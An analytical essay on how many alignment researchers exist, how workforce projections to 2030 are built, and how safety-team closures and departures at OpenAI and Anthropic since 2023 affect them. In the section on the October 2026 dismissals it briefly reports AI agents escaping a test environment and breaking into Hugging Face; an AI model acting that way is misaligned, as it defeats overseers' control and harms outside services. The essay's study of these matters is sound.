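# Safety team turnover at frontier AI labs and projections of the alignment workforce

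## Why the number of alignment researchers enters estimates of AI risk

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and on detecting when they do not. Alignment concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) gives the examples of an aligned system that tries to meet its user's demands but is too stupid to succeed, and one that faithfully runs a phishing attack for a scammer. Researchers worry most that a very capable system will work towards something its developers never intended, and that people will no longer be able to stop it.

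A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its main input is computing power. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes a lab as dividing that power among serving customers, developing stronger models, and safety research. Gan counts alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing as safety research. Labs also employ people to work on misuse safeguards and policy. Safety staff includes these people as well as the safety researchers, so it is a wider group than alignment researchers, and the two are easy to confuse when counting.

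Employment of alignment researchers at the labs has been unsteady. OpenAI, for instance, closed its Superalignment team in 2024. Yet forecasts of how much alignment research people will do before very capable AI arrives mostly extend a smooth curve. How much less certain should those forecasts be once they account for turnover at the labs, meaning people joining and leaving teams for any reason? Would the extra uncertainty change anyone's estimate of the risk?

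### A race between two dates

A catastrophe model calculates the probability of AI catastrophe from stated inputs. Catastrophe usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of these models compare two dates. One is when AI becomes capable enough to do irreversible harm if its goals are wrong. The other is when researchers learn how to get the goals right or how to contain a system whose goals are wrong. If researchers learn this first, this danger mostly passes. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends on how likely they are to learn it too late, and on how bad things would be if they did.

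Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* asks users of the forecasting site whether a solution will come before "weak" artificial general intelligence, and 212 forecasters gave this a median probability of 1 percent and a mean of 4.5 percent. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* explains that the control problem includes alignment but also other approaches, such as constraining what a system can do. Forecasters who gave low probabilities don't necessarily expect disaster, because the question doesn't ask about catastrophe and "solved" is a demanding standard to meet before a weak form of general intelligence arrives.

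*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates how the risk depends on the time available for alignment research before superintelligent AI arrives. McAleese put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50 percent if a superintelligence were built that same year, and thought it might have been 90 percent or more with no alignment work at all. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent for the century already assumed a serious effort to reduce the risk. By McAleese's estimate, each further year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the whole problem would take roughly fifty years. A superintelligence that arrives in 2032 would therefore carry a 40 percent risk, and one that arrives in 2052 would carry 20 percent.

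The number of researchers is one of the factors that determine how fast risk falls each year. McAleese expects risk to fall faster with more researchers, because they can work on separate parts of the problem at once and because a larger pool tends to contain better people at the top. However, a bigger field may get less out of each person. The calculation has no separate term for headcount, whose effect is included in the estimate of one point a year. McAleese calls that estimate very uncertain, and readers who think the field will be half as large as expected have to decide for themselves how to adjust it.

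Other writers have included the number of researchers directly in their formulas. In one calculator, discussed under *How much does work in AI safety help the world* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises linearly with the number of safety researchers. A commenter there found this slightly strange and suggested counting research-years instead. Under *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, on the same forum, another commenter proposed a fixed percentage cut in risk for every doubling of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, and tried values of 5 to 10 percent. Doubling all the work done so far would bring a 50 percent risk down to between 45 and 47.5 percent. The choice of formula matters a good deal for turnover, because the linear formula gives every lost researcher the same effect on risk, while in the doubling formula losing a few dozen people for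 a year only slightly reduces a total built up over many years.

The newest models of AI risk tend to replace people with computing power. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates, so whatever researchers learn now lowers the danger of every later AI system. Timing still matters, because in Gan's main scenario a lab that must keep its monthly risk under a fixed ceiling needs at least 17.2 months of research with all its computing power devoted to safety, and it has at most 30 months to finish development. Staff numbers would have to enter the model through the productivity of safety research, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured in units of risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models labs racing one another, also includes a yield on safety work. In that model, the gap in risk between racing and coordinating shrinks from 69 percentage points to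 21 when the assumed full-speed risk drops from 75 percent to 25.

Some estimates don't include the pace of alignment research. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the risk at about 5 percent by 2070, using a chain of six premises that starts with the feasibility of powerful AI agents and ends with the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. More researchers could change this estimate mainly through the premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. A workforce forecast can inform a judgement about that premise, but it is not a direct input to the estimate.

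Researchers also disagree about how much alignment work remains, and the headcount matters less to those who think most of it is done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in the belief that current strategies were enough and that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment. By contrast, *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from March 2026, guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and will not be finished before superintelligence. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. Whether the field has 800 people or 1,200 in a given year matters much only if something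 like this second view is right.

### Entrants, leavers and the growth curve

A workforce projection is an estimate of how many people will do alignment research in a future year. Its unit is normally the full-time equivalent, or FTE: one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work adding up to it, so that two researchers at 20 hours a week make one FTE. Whatever method a forecaster uses, the result has to obey an identity:

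next year's staff = this year's staff + entrants − leavers

Whether a researcher counts as a leaver depends on whether the count covers a single lab or the whole field. A researcher who moves from OpenAI's alignment team to Anthropic's leaves one company and joins another, but neither leaves nor enters the field. A lab loss is a researcher leaving one lab's safety work. It is also a field loss only if that person stops doing alignment research altogether.

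A projection that extends a growth rate reflects only the difference between the number of people who join the field and the number who leave. Suppose a field of 600 FTEs grows by 21 percent in a year, to 726. To take two invented cases, 126 people might have joined and none left, or 246 might have joined and 120 left. The projection is the same in both cases, but if half as many people had joined that year, the field would have grown to 663 in the first case and only 603 in the second. A forecaster who extends the curve therefore assumes that entrants will keep outnumbering leavers by the same share of the field.

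The assumption is explicit in two counts by McAleese, who has both surveyed the field and modelled the risk. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists organisations and estimates the current staff of each. McAleese had to guess their past staff numbers, and assumed that every organisation had grown linearly from zero in its founding year. Under that rule, an organisation that hired forty people and lost twenty looks the same as one that hired twenty and kept them all.

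*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a simpler rule that makes a stronger assumption about turnover. It assigns each organisation its present staff in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 FTEs in every year from 2010. When a reader objected that the totals for 2015 looked too high, McAleese agreed and named this rule as the reason. People leave the dataset only when a whole organisation closes, as three do in 2024: the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a research group at New York University, with 25 FTEs between them. OpenAI has 15 FTEs in every year from 2016 to 2025, although it set up and shut its Superalignment team in that period. This is not a serious fault in a rough count of the field's size, but it means that the fitted growth rate of 21 percent a year gives no information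 about how often lab teams shrink.

A projection's central estimate is the forecaster's best guess, and the range around it shows how far off that guess could reasonably be. McAleese's 2022 count of technical researchers had a central estimate of 277 and a range of 99 to 558. The projection built on it, of about 1,000 researchers by the end of the decade, had no range.

Turnover can affect either the central estimate or the range around it. If people leave faster than the forecaster assumed, year after year, the central estimate should be lowered. If a lab is equally likely to add or lose 50 alignment researchers next year, the best guess for the field stays the same but the range widens. Most of the argument about instability at the labs concerns this second effect. It depends on how unpredictably safety teams have grown and shrunk, so evidence that they have had a bad few years does not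 settle it.

### The case for a wider range

Set out in steps, the argument from lab turnover to a wider range has four premises:

1. Workforce projections assume smooth growth.
2. Staffing inside frontier labs moves in jumps.
3. The jumps change alignment effort in the field as a whole, and do not only move people between employers.
4. The labs hold enough of the workforce for the jumps to show in the total.

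Therefore, projections should have a wider range than smooth growth implies.

The first two premises are fairly safe. McAleese's fitted curves are smooth by construction, and no published projection of the alignment workforce appears to model turnover at the labs with separate figures for people who join and people who leave. The later calculations of turnover's effect are therefore illustrations based on stated assumptions, not on a published forecast. The workforce can also change suddenly, because a company can close a team, or move a large group of engineers into safety work, in a single decision. Such a team-level shock differs from ordinary resignations, which come one at a time and partly average out across a field of several hundred people.

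The disputed premises are 3 and 4. Many people who leave a lab's safety team go on doing the same kind of work elsewhere, which weakens premise 3. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats this as part of a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers move there. Anthropic's founders, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, had themselves left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. Their departure looked like a heavy loss from inside OpenAI, but it gave the field a larger employer. McAleese's 2025 table lists 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. Premise 3 can still hold if moves interrupt projects or if enough of the leavers give up alignment research, but a list of departures cannot establish either.

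Premise 4 is about concentration, the degree to which a few employers employ most of the workforce. In McAleese's 2025 table, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85 of 604 active technical FTEs, or 14 percent. If all three lost a third of those people in the same year and none of them found another job in the field, the total would fall by less than 5 percent. At a growth rate of 21 percent a year, the field would recover that loss in about three months.

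The figures may well be too low, though. Readers of the 2025 count told McAleese that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked small, and McAleese agreed that they could be. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and company pages and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said this was too low but declined to give a better number. Glass.ai counted security workers and temporary fellows as well as alignment researchers, so its 373 cannot directly replace McAleese's 85. But if even half of those people do alignment research, the labs' share of the field is far above 14 percent, and premise 4 looks much stronger.

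## How the workforce is counted and projected

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, and the frontier labs do not publish how many they employ, so anyone who wants a total has to compile it from staff pages, job profiles and the names on research papers. McAleese did this and found about 300 full-time equivalents in technical safety work in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. These are the most detailed counts available and the obvious base for a projection.

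### From a list of organisations to a growth rate

Each count began as a list of organisations. For the 2025 list, McAleese searched with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from web pages, then used the organisations' websites to estimate their staff. In the comments under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese explained that each headcount was "an intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its research output and the people associated with it. When a reader asked about the low figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, McAleese said that published research agendas had also guided the estimates, and that the figures were meant to cover only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability.

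The 2022 count gave an uncertainty range for each estimate. It put OpenAI at 20 researchers, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 50, DeepMind at 20 (5 to 60) and Anthropic at 15 (5 to 40). Anthropic's was the only technical entry that McAleese marked as low confidence. The largest entry, 80 people, was a hand-checked list of people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and worked at none of the listed organisations.

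McAleese's overall range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, which assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, many would cancel, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a range of very roughly 200 to 375. The right range is probably somewhere between the two. A miscount at one university group is unrelated to a miscount at OpenAI, but overlooking researchers whose job titles don't mention safety would lower many entries at once. The 2025 table has no ranges, so nobody can repeat this calculation for the newer figures.

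The last step turns the list into a history. McAleese gave each organisation a headcount for every year since its founding, added up the headcounts year by year, and fitted an exponential curve:

N(t) = N(0) × (1 + g)^t

Here N is the number of FTEs, t is the time in years and g is the annual growth rate. The estimate of g was 28 percent from the 2022 data and 21 percent from the 2025 data. At 21 percent, the field doubles about every 3.6 years. For most organisations, though, McAleese had only a present size and a founding date, and used the rule for filling in past years to get the rest of the history.

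Two totals for 2025 are in circulation, 620 and 604 active technical FTEs, both from McAleese. The table behind the first total listed Apart Research, an organisation that runs research hackathons, once with 10 people and again with 40. After a reader noticed, McAleese removed the duplicate and listed Apart at 30, and the corrected total is 604. The correction removed 20 FTEs, more than the table lists for all of OpenAI, but the published total fell by only 16 because the first total did not match the sum of its rows.

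### What the 21 percent measures

The 2025 rule gives an organisation its present size in every year since its founding, so it can add to the field's growth only in the year it opens and reduce it only in the year it closes. Sorting the corrected table by founding date shows where the recent growth came from.

| Year | FTEs at organisations founded that year | FTEs at organisations closed that year | Active total | Growth |
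|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | 386 | |
| 2023 | 136 | 0 | 522 | 35% |
| 2024 | 83 | 25 | 580 | 11% |
| 2025 | 24 | 0 | 604 | 4% |

The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which all test AI models, account for 100 of the 136 FTEs in 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic add nothing in any of these years. All 40 of Anthropic's people appear in 2021, the year it was founded. OpenAI's entry stays at 15, although according to figures a reader quoted to McAleese, the company's total staff had grown from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000. The 21 percent therefore reflects how fast people have set up safety organisations, weighted by the size those organisations have reached since, more than how fast the organisations have hired.

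Comparing the two counts shows some of the staff movement that each misses on its own. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's estimate rose from 20 to 30 for Google DeepMind and from 15 to 40 for Anthropic, and fell from 20 to 15 for OpenAI. The fall at OpenAI is the only possible sign of the end of the Superalignment team in either count, but it could just as well be noise, since the 2022 range for OpenAI ran from 5 to 50. The 2025 dataset also gives 15 for OpenAI in 2022, so it shows no fall.

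The rule also makes the curve look more reliable than it is. Forecasters often estimate a projection's likely error from how widely past values scatter around the fitted line. Here the rule removed each organisation's ups and downs before McAleese fitted the curve, so part of the smoothness comes from the method. The small scatter is therefore not evidence that staffing at the labs has been steady, and an error range calculated from it would be too narrow.

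The falling growth rates in the table also raise doubts about whether growth is exponential. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggested that the points looked more like an S-curve, in which fast growth levels off. McAleese replied in September that the data did not yet include all the organisations that would be founded in 2025. That can explain some of the slowdown but perhaps not all of it, because 24 FTEs in about nine months is a much slower pace than 83 in the whole of 2024. But new organisations are small and hard to find. Since the rule uses present size, organisations founded in 2025 will also look bigger in any later count, once they have had time to hire.

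### The forecast for 2025

The method has been tested once. McAleese's 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but McAleese first counted 620, or 604 after the correction. The forecast was 22 percent below the first count and 20 percent below the corrected one. One error gives little indication of how large such errors usually are. That it was an underestimate still matters, because an argument about people leaving labs can easily give the impression that the projections must be too high.

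The projection fell short mainly because its curve was already too low in 2022. A curve that grows by 28 percent a year and reaches 484 in 2025 passes through about 231 in 2022, but McAleese had counted 277 people that year. Starting from 277 and growing at the same rate, the projection would have reached 581 in 2025, within 4 percent of the corrected count.

The 28 percent annual growth rate does not show that the newer 21 percent is too low, because the 2025 list is also more complete. It includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were left out of the first count, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which was founded in 2018 and has 20 FTEs. Comparing the two totals counts these additions as growth. Using only the 2025 dataset and its own rule, the field had 386 people in 2022 and grew by 16 percent a year to reach 604. Growth was 26 percent a year if the starting point is the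 round figure of 300 that McAleese gives for 2022, and 30 percent if it is the unrounded 277. The same author's data are therefore compatible with growth rates at least ten percentage points apart over the same three years.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that "deployed research talent" is growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, while applications to MATS are growing by a factor of 1.5 among would-be mentors and faster still among trainees. It isn't clear whether the 1.25 describes MATS graduates or the whole field, and Kidd would have liked to substantiate the essay more fully. The figure, equivalent to 25 percent a year, falls within the range of 16 to 26 percent, but it is not fully independent of McAleese's work because Kidd supplied data for the 2025 list. By Kidd's account, the frontier companies have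 been growing two- to threefold a year, so safety research would be falling behind even at the faster rates.

### How many people the count misses

Most objections to the 2025 count are that it is too low. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. The 2022 analysis listed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 analysis lists more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if earlier counts missed people already working in the field, the latest one must too, and put the present undercount at 50 to 100 percent. The true figure would then be 930 to 1,240 rather than 620.

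McAleese called this a good observation and said the figures were revised because the newer list includes more organisations and the rule for estimating past years now assumes constant size instead of gradual growth. Only the first reason supports the reader's inference. The new rule raises the 2016 figure even if nobody was overlooked, so the size of the past revisions exaggerates how many people are missing today.

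There is, however, more direct evidence that the count missed people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, told McAleese that it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table. The 2022 count had given the same group 25. Another reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40, compared with 30 in the table. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the Berkeley researcher objected more broadly that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who do the same work under another name. Chinese institutes were another gap, as the technical table seems to include only one Chinese group, ten people at Peking University.

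McAleese "totally" agreed that the figure was a proxy. It would leave out a researcher who spends half the week on ordinary language-model research and half on alignment methods, and McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people. The 2022 count had one, which included 80 of the 277 people. Before the second count, in the 2024 forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese had guessed that safety research in academia had grown faster than the new organisations had, and that the real total could be much higher than the model's.

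Some people are also counted wrongly, since not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research. This overcounting seems larger in McAleese's separate count of about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. A member of a Cambridge centre listed there with 25 FTEs thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most capable AI systems. For technical research, the Berkeley researcher expected more people to be missing than wrongly included, and nobody in the discussion argued the opposite.

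### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Other counts differ from McAleese's mainly because they define the work differently. In early 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, which is close to McAleese's 300. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* also estimates that 800 people worked in complementary roles. Including them would triple the total, but the organisation called that figure of 800 highly uncertain.

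More recent figures are vaguer. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, knows the organisations and is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. Todd says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, but has not published them. No full count from 2026 appears to have replaced McAleese's.

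In June 2026, two safety researchers argued in their post *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They counted the Alignment Research Center, some people at Google DeepMind, scattered individuals at universities or on their own, and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. They classed most other safety research as indirect, including capability tests and AI control (methods for getting safe work out of a model that may be misaligned). A commenter objected that techniques for supervising and understanding today's models will probably carry over to stronger ones, and put direct alignment work at "a few hundred people". A more careful headcount would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about which research will turn out to help.

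A stricter definition could cut the total in the 2025 table by more than a third, even if every headcount stayed the same. Of the 604 FTEs, McAleese labelled 137 as evaluations, control, AI security or forecasting. Another 83 belong to MATS, Constellation, Apart, PIBBSS and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which Kidd describes as field-building organisations. Removing both groups leaves 384 FTEs and raises the combined share of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from 14 to 22 percent. This is stricter than it should be, because evaluators who look for misaligned behaviour are doing alignment research in the ordinary sense of the term, and some people at the field-building organisations do research.

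The problem of defining safety work is worse at the labs, because job titles reveal so little. Glass.ai's search for Mint covered labs with more than 11,000 employees in total and had to consider people whose only title was "member of technical staff". Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and not "siloed into one function". If that is right, no list of safety teams can be complete, but outsiders can't check the claim. For OpenAI, testimony put the number of people working on safety at about 200, while McAleese's table lists 15 FTEs. The difference is too large to be explained by guesswork about one team. Most of it presumably arises because the testimony covers all safety staff and the table covers a few research teams.

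### The plain projection to 2030

McAleese's 2025 analysis gives no figures for later years, but extending its growth rate takes one line of arithmetic. Starting from the 620 FTEs first published for 2025:

620 × 1.21^5 ≈ 1,608 FTEs in 2030

Starting from the corrected count of 604 would give 1,567, a difference too small to matter beside the other errors, most of which make the count too low. Growth of 16 percent gives about 1,302 FTEs, and growth of 26 percent gives about 1,969. These rates are five points below and above the fitted rate of 21 percent. They also roughly match the range of growth rates in McAleese's data for 2022 to 2025, which vary with the method used to fill in past years. The range between them is not a 90 percent interval, and no other probability is attached to it.

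The next table adds the suspected undercount, by starting from 930 and 1,240 people as well as 620.

| Annual growth | From 620 in 2025 | From 930 in 2025 | From 1,240 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1,302 | 1,953 | 2,604 |
| 21% | 1,608 | 2,412 | 3,216 |
| 26% | 1,969 | 2,953 | 3,938 |

Raising or lowering the growth rate by five percentage points changes the central projection for 2030 by 300 to 360 people, while doubling the starting count changes it by 1,608. The projected number of alignment researchers therefore depends more on the starting count than on the growth rate.

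Growth at a constant rate also requires a larger intake each year. The field has to add 130 people net in 2026, but 279 in 2030, which is about as many as McAleese found in the whole field in 2022. A shortage of trainees is unlikely to prevent this. Technical research fellowships, the usual way into the field, will graduate an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Some of those people already work in safety, and others will never get a job in it. Even so, if one in ten became a new full-time researcher, the field would gain 200 to 250 people that year before any departures, well above the 130 required. Experienced researchers to supervise them are scarce, and breaking up a senior team may affect that supply more than the team's share of the headcount suggests.

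Turnover matters to projections even if the count of researchers has large errors, because many uses of a projection depend on how much the field will grow relative to its present size. McAleese's estimate that risk falls by about one percentage point a year, for example, already reflects the work of everyone doing the research at the time, whether or not they were counted. If the count misses the same proportion of researchers in 2025 and 2030, the error cancels, and the field grows by a factor of 2.6 whether it started with 620 people or 1,240. Losses and hiring at the labs, however, change the growth factor itself, by an amount that depends on the share of the workforce that the labs employ.

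## Team closures, departures and reassignments since 2023

Outsiders learn about staffing changes at the frontier labs from resignation posts, leaked memos, court testimony and the occasional company announcement. The table lists the main reported events since 2023. Some rows overlap, so adding up the numbers would count some people twice. Jan Leike, for example, is counted in both the closure of Superalignment and the wider fall in OpenAI's safety staff in 2024.

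| Date | Lab | Event | People | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Closure of Superalignment | About 20 | Both leaders resigned; some of the others moved to other OpenAI teams |
| By August 2024 | OpenAI | Fall in staff working on the safety of future, very capable AI | About 30, down to about 16 | Resigned, mostly one at a time |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Closure of AGI Readiness | Size not public | Leader resigned; other teams took over some of the work |
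| 2024 to 2025 | OpenAI | Exits of Lilian Weng, Rosie Campbell, Steven Adler and Andrea Vallone | 4 | Left |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Closure of Mission Alignment | 7 | Moved to other teams; the former leader resigned in July |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Exit of Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | 1 | Resigned |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Exit of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | 1 | Left; safety teams now report to a research vice-president |
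| July 2026 | OpenAI | Reported closure of Preparedness | Size not public | Duties reportedly went to other teams; OpenAI says the team still exists |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Exit of Jacob Coxon | 1 | Resigned; did not work on safety |
| About 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | 3 | Dismissed |
| The same week | OpenAI | Exit of David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports | 1 | Resigned |
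| Before 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Transfers into safety and security work | Dozens | Reassigned from model development |
| From 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Further transfers into safety and security work | More than 100 | Reassigned from other technical work |

Most of these people were safety staff, but fewer were alignment researchers. A closure, departure or reassignment matters for a workforce projection if it changes how many people do alignment research, and several of the best-known ones probably changed that number very little.

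### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview that it had about 20 people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then closed the team. Leike complained that safety had lost out to products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

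Not all members of the team left alignment research when it closed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, as saying that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. The number who moved and the share of their time spent on their earlier work are not public.

Kokotajlo also said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, he said, only about 16 remained, a fall of nearly half within a year. He did not think the exits were coordinated, and said people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

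The estimate comes from one critic of the company, who had left before the interview. It is still fairly credible because Goldman names ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and the cofounder John Schulman, and they account for most of the fall of 14. The estimate is weaker as a count of alignment researchers. "AGI safety" seems to include some governance work as well as technical research, so fewer than 14 alignment researchers may have left.

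McAleese's dataset does not show this decline, since it lists 15 FTEs at OpenAI in every year. The group in Kokotajlo's estimate would have been about twice that size in 2023, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same people.

The loss was small for the field as a whole. Even if all 14 people had left alignment research, they would have been 2.4 percent of the 580 technical FTEs in McAleese's table for 2024. At a growth rate of 21 percent a year, the field would add that many people in about six weeks.

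OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, which mainly affected policy work. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who led the team and resigned that month, had been working on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he gave limits on publishing as one reason for his departure. These are serious complaints about the company, but a count of technical alignment researchers would probably never have included him.

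More people left over the following year. Rosie Campbell left after AGI Readiness closed, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, and Fortune (2025) covered the exit of the safety researcher Steven Adler in January. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, also left, and Johannes Heidecke took over the role in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage. Her job shows how broadly a company with a popular chatbot now uses the term "safety".

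Preparedness, the OpenAI team that assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, also changed leaders frequently. OpenAI moved the team's former head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work, and the company's top official for catastrophic risk later stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry's move was particularly alarming. A change of leader may well affect what the remaining people work on, even though it does not alter the headcount.

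### Mission Alignment and the 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and transferred all seven employees to other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, reports that OpenAI set up the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team's name makes the closure easy to misread. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo says it was apparently that, which differs from Platformer's account.

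Promoting a company's mission can include work that helps safety, but it is not research on how to control a system smarter than people, so a careful count of alignment researchers would probably have fallen by fewer than seven, and possibly not at all. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later.

The July 2026 reorganisation affected many more people, but with no reported change in headcount. Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, presented the reorganisation as a way to involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety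 organisation under a research leader.

It is less clear what happened to Preparedness. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff on separate teams took over different parts of its work, such as biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added OpenAI's response on 18 August, in which the company disputed the report and said the team remained.

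Both sides could be describing the same change, since a team can keep its name after the company reassigns its main duties to people elsewhere. Engadget also mentions staff cuts but gives no number. OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left around the same time. Until someone publishes staff lists from before and after July, forecasters should treat this as a reorganisation with an unknown effect on headcount, not as a closure in which the whole team left.

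### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. All three had worked on the investigation of a July incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to examine what happened, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

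OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking its confidentiality rules. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a company statement of 9 October, which said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

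The researchers reject this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

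OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. Either way, OpenAI lost three people who worked on safety. Any further effect on the workforce depends on who is right, or at least on whom their former colleagues believe. The letter argued that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, more people may leave over the next year and fewer good candidates may apply, though it is too early to measure either effect.

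David Robinson left in the same week. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The company replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

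Robinson's job was to explain to the public how OpenAI had tested its models and what it had found. Some headlines call Robinson a safety leader, which is fair, but Robinson did not run safety systems. Losing the person in this role may weaken outside scrutiny of the company, but it would remove little or no alignment research.

### Two resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, Sharma described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Sharma also cited bioterrorism among other concerns. Sharma counts as safety staff, but whether Sharma was also an alignment researcher depends on how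 much of the team's work concerned models' own aims rather than misuse by people, and the two often share methods. Neither article reports that Anthropic closed the team or that others left with Sharma.

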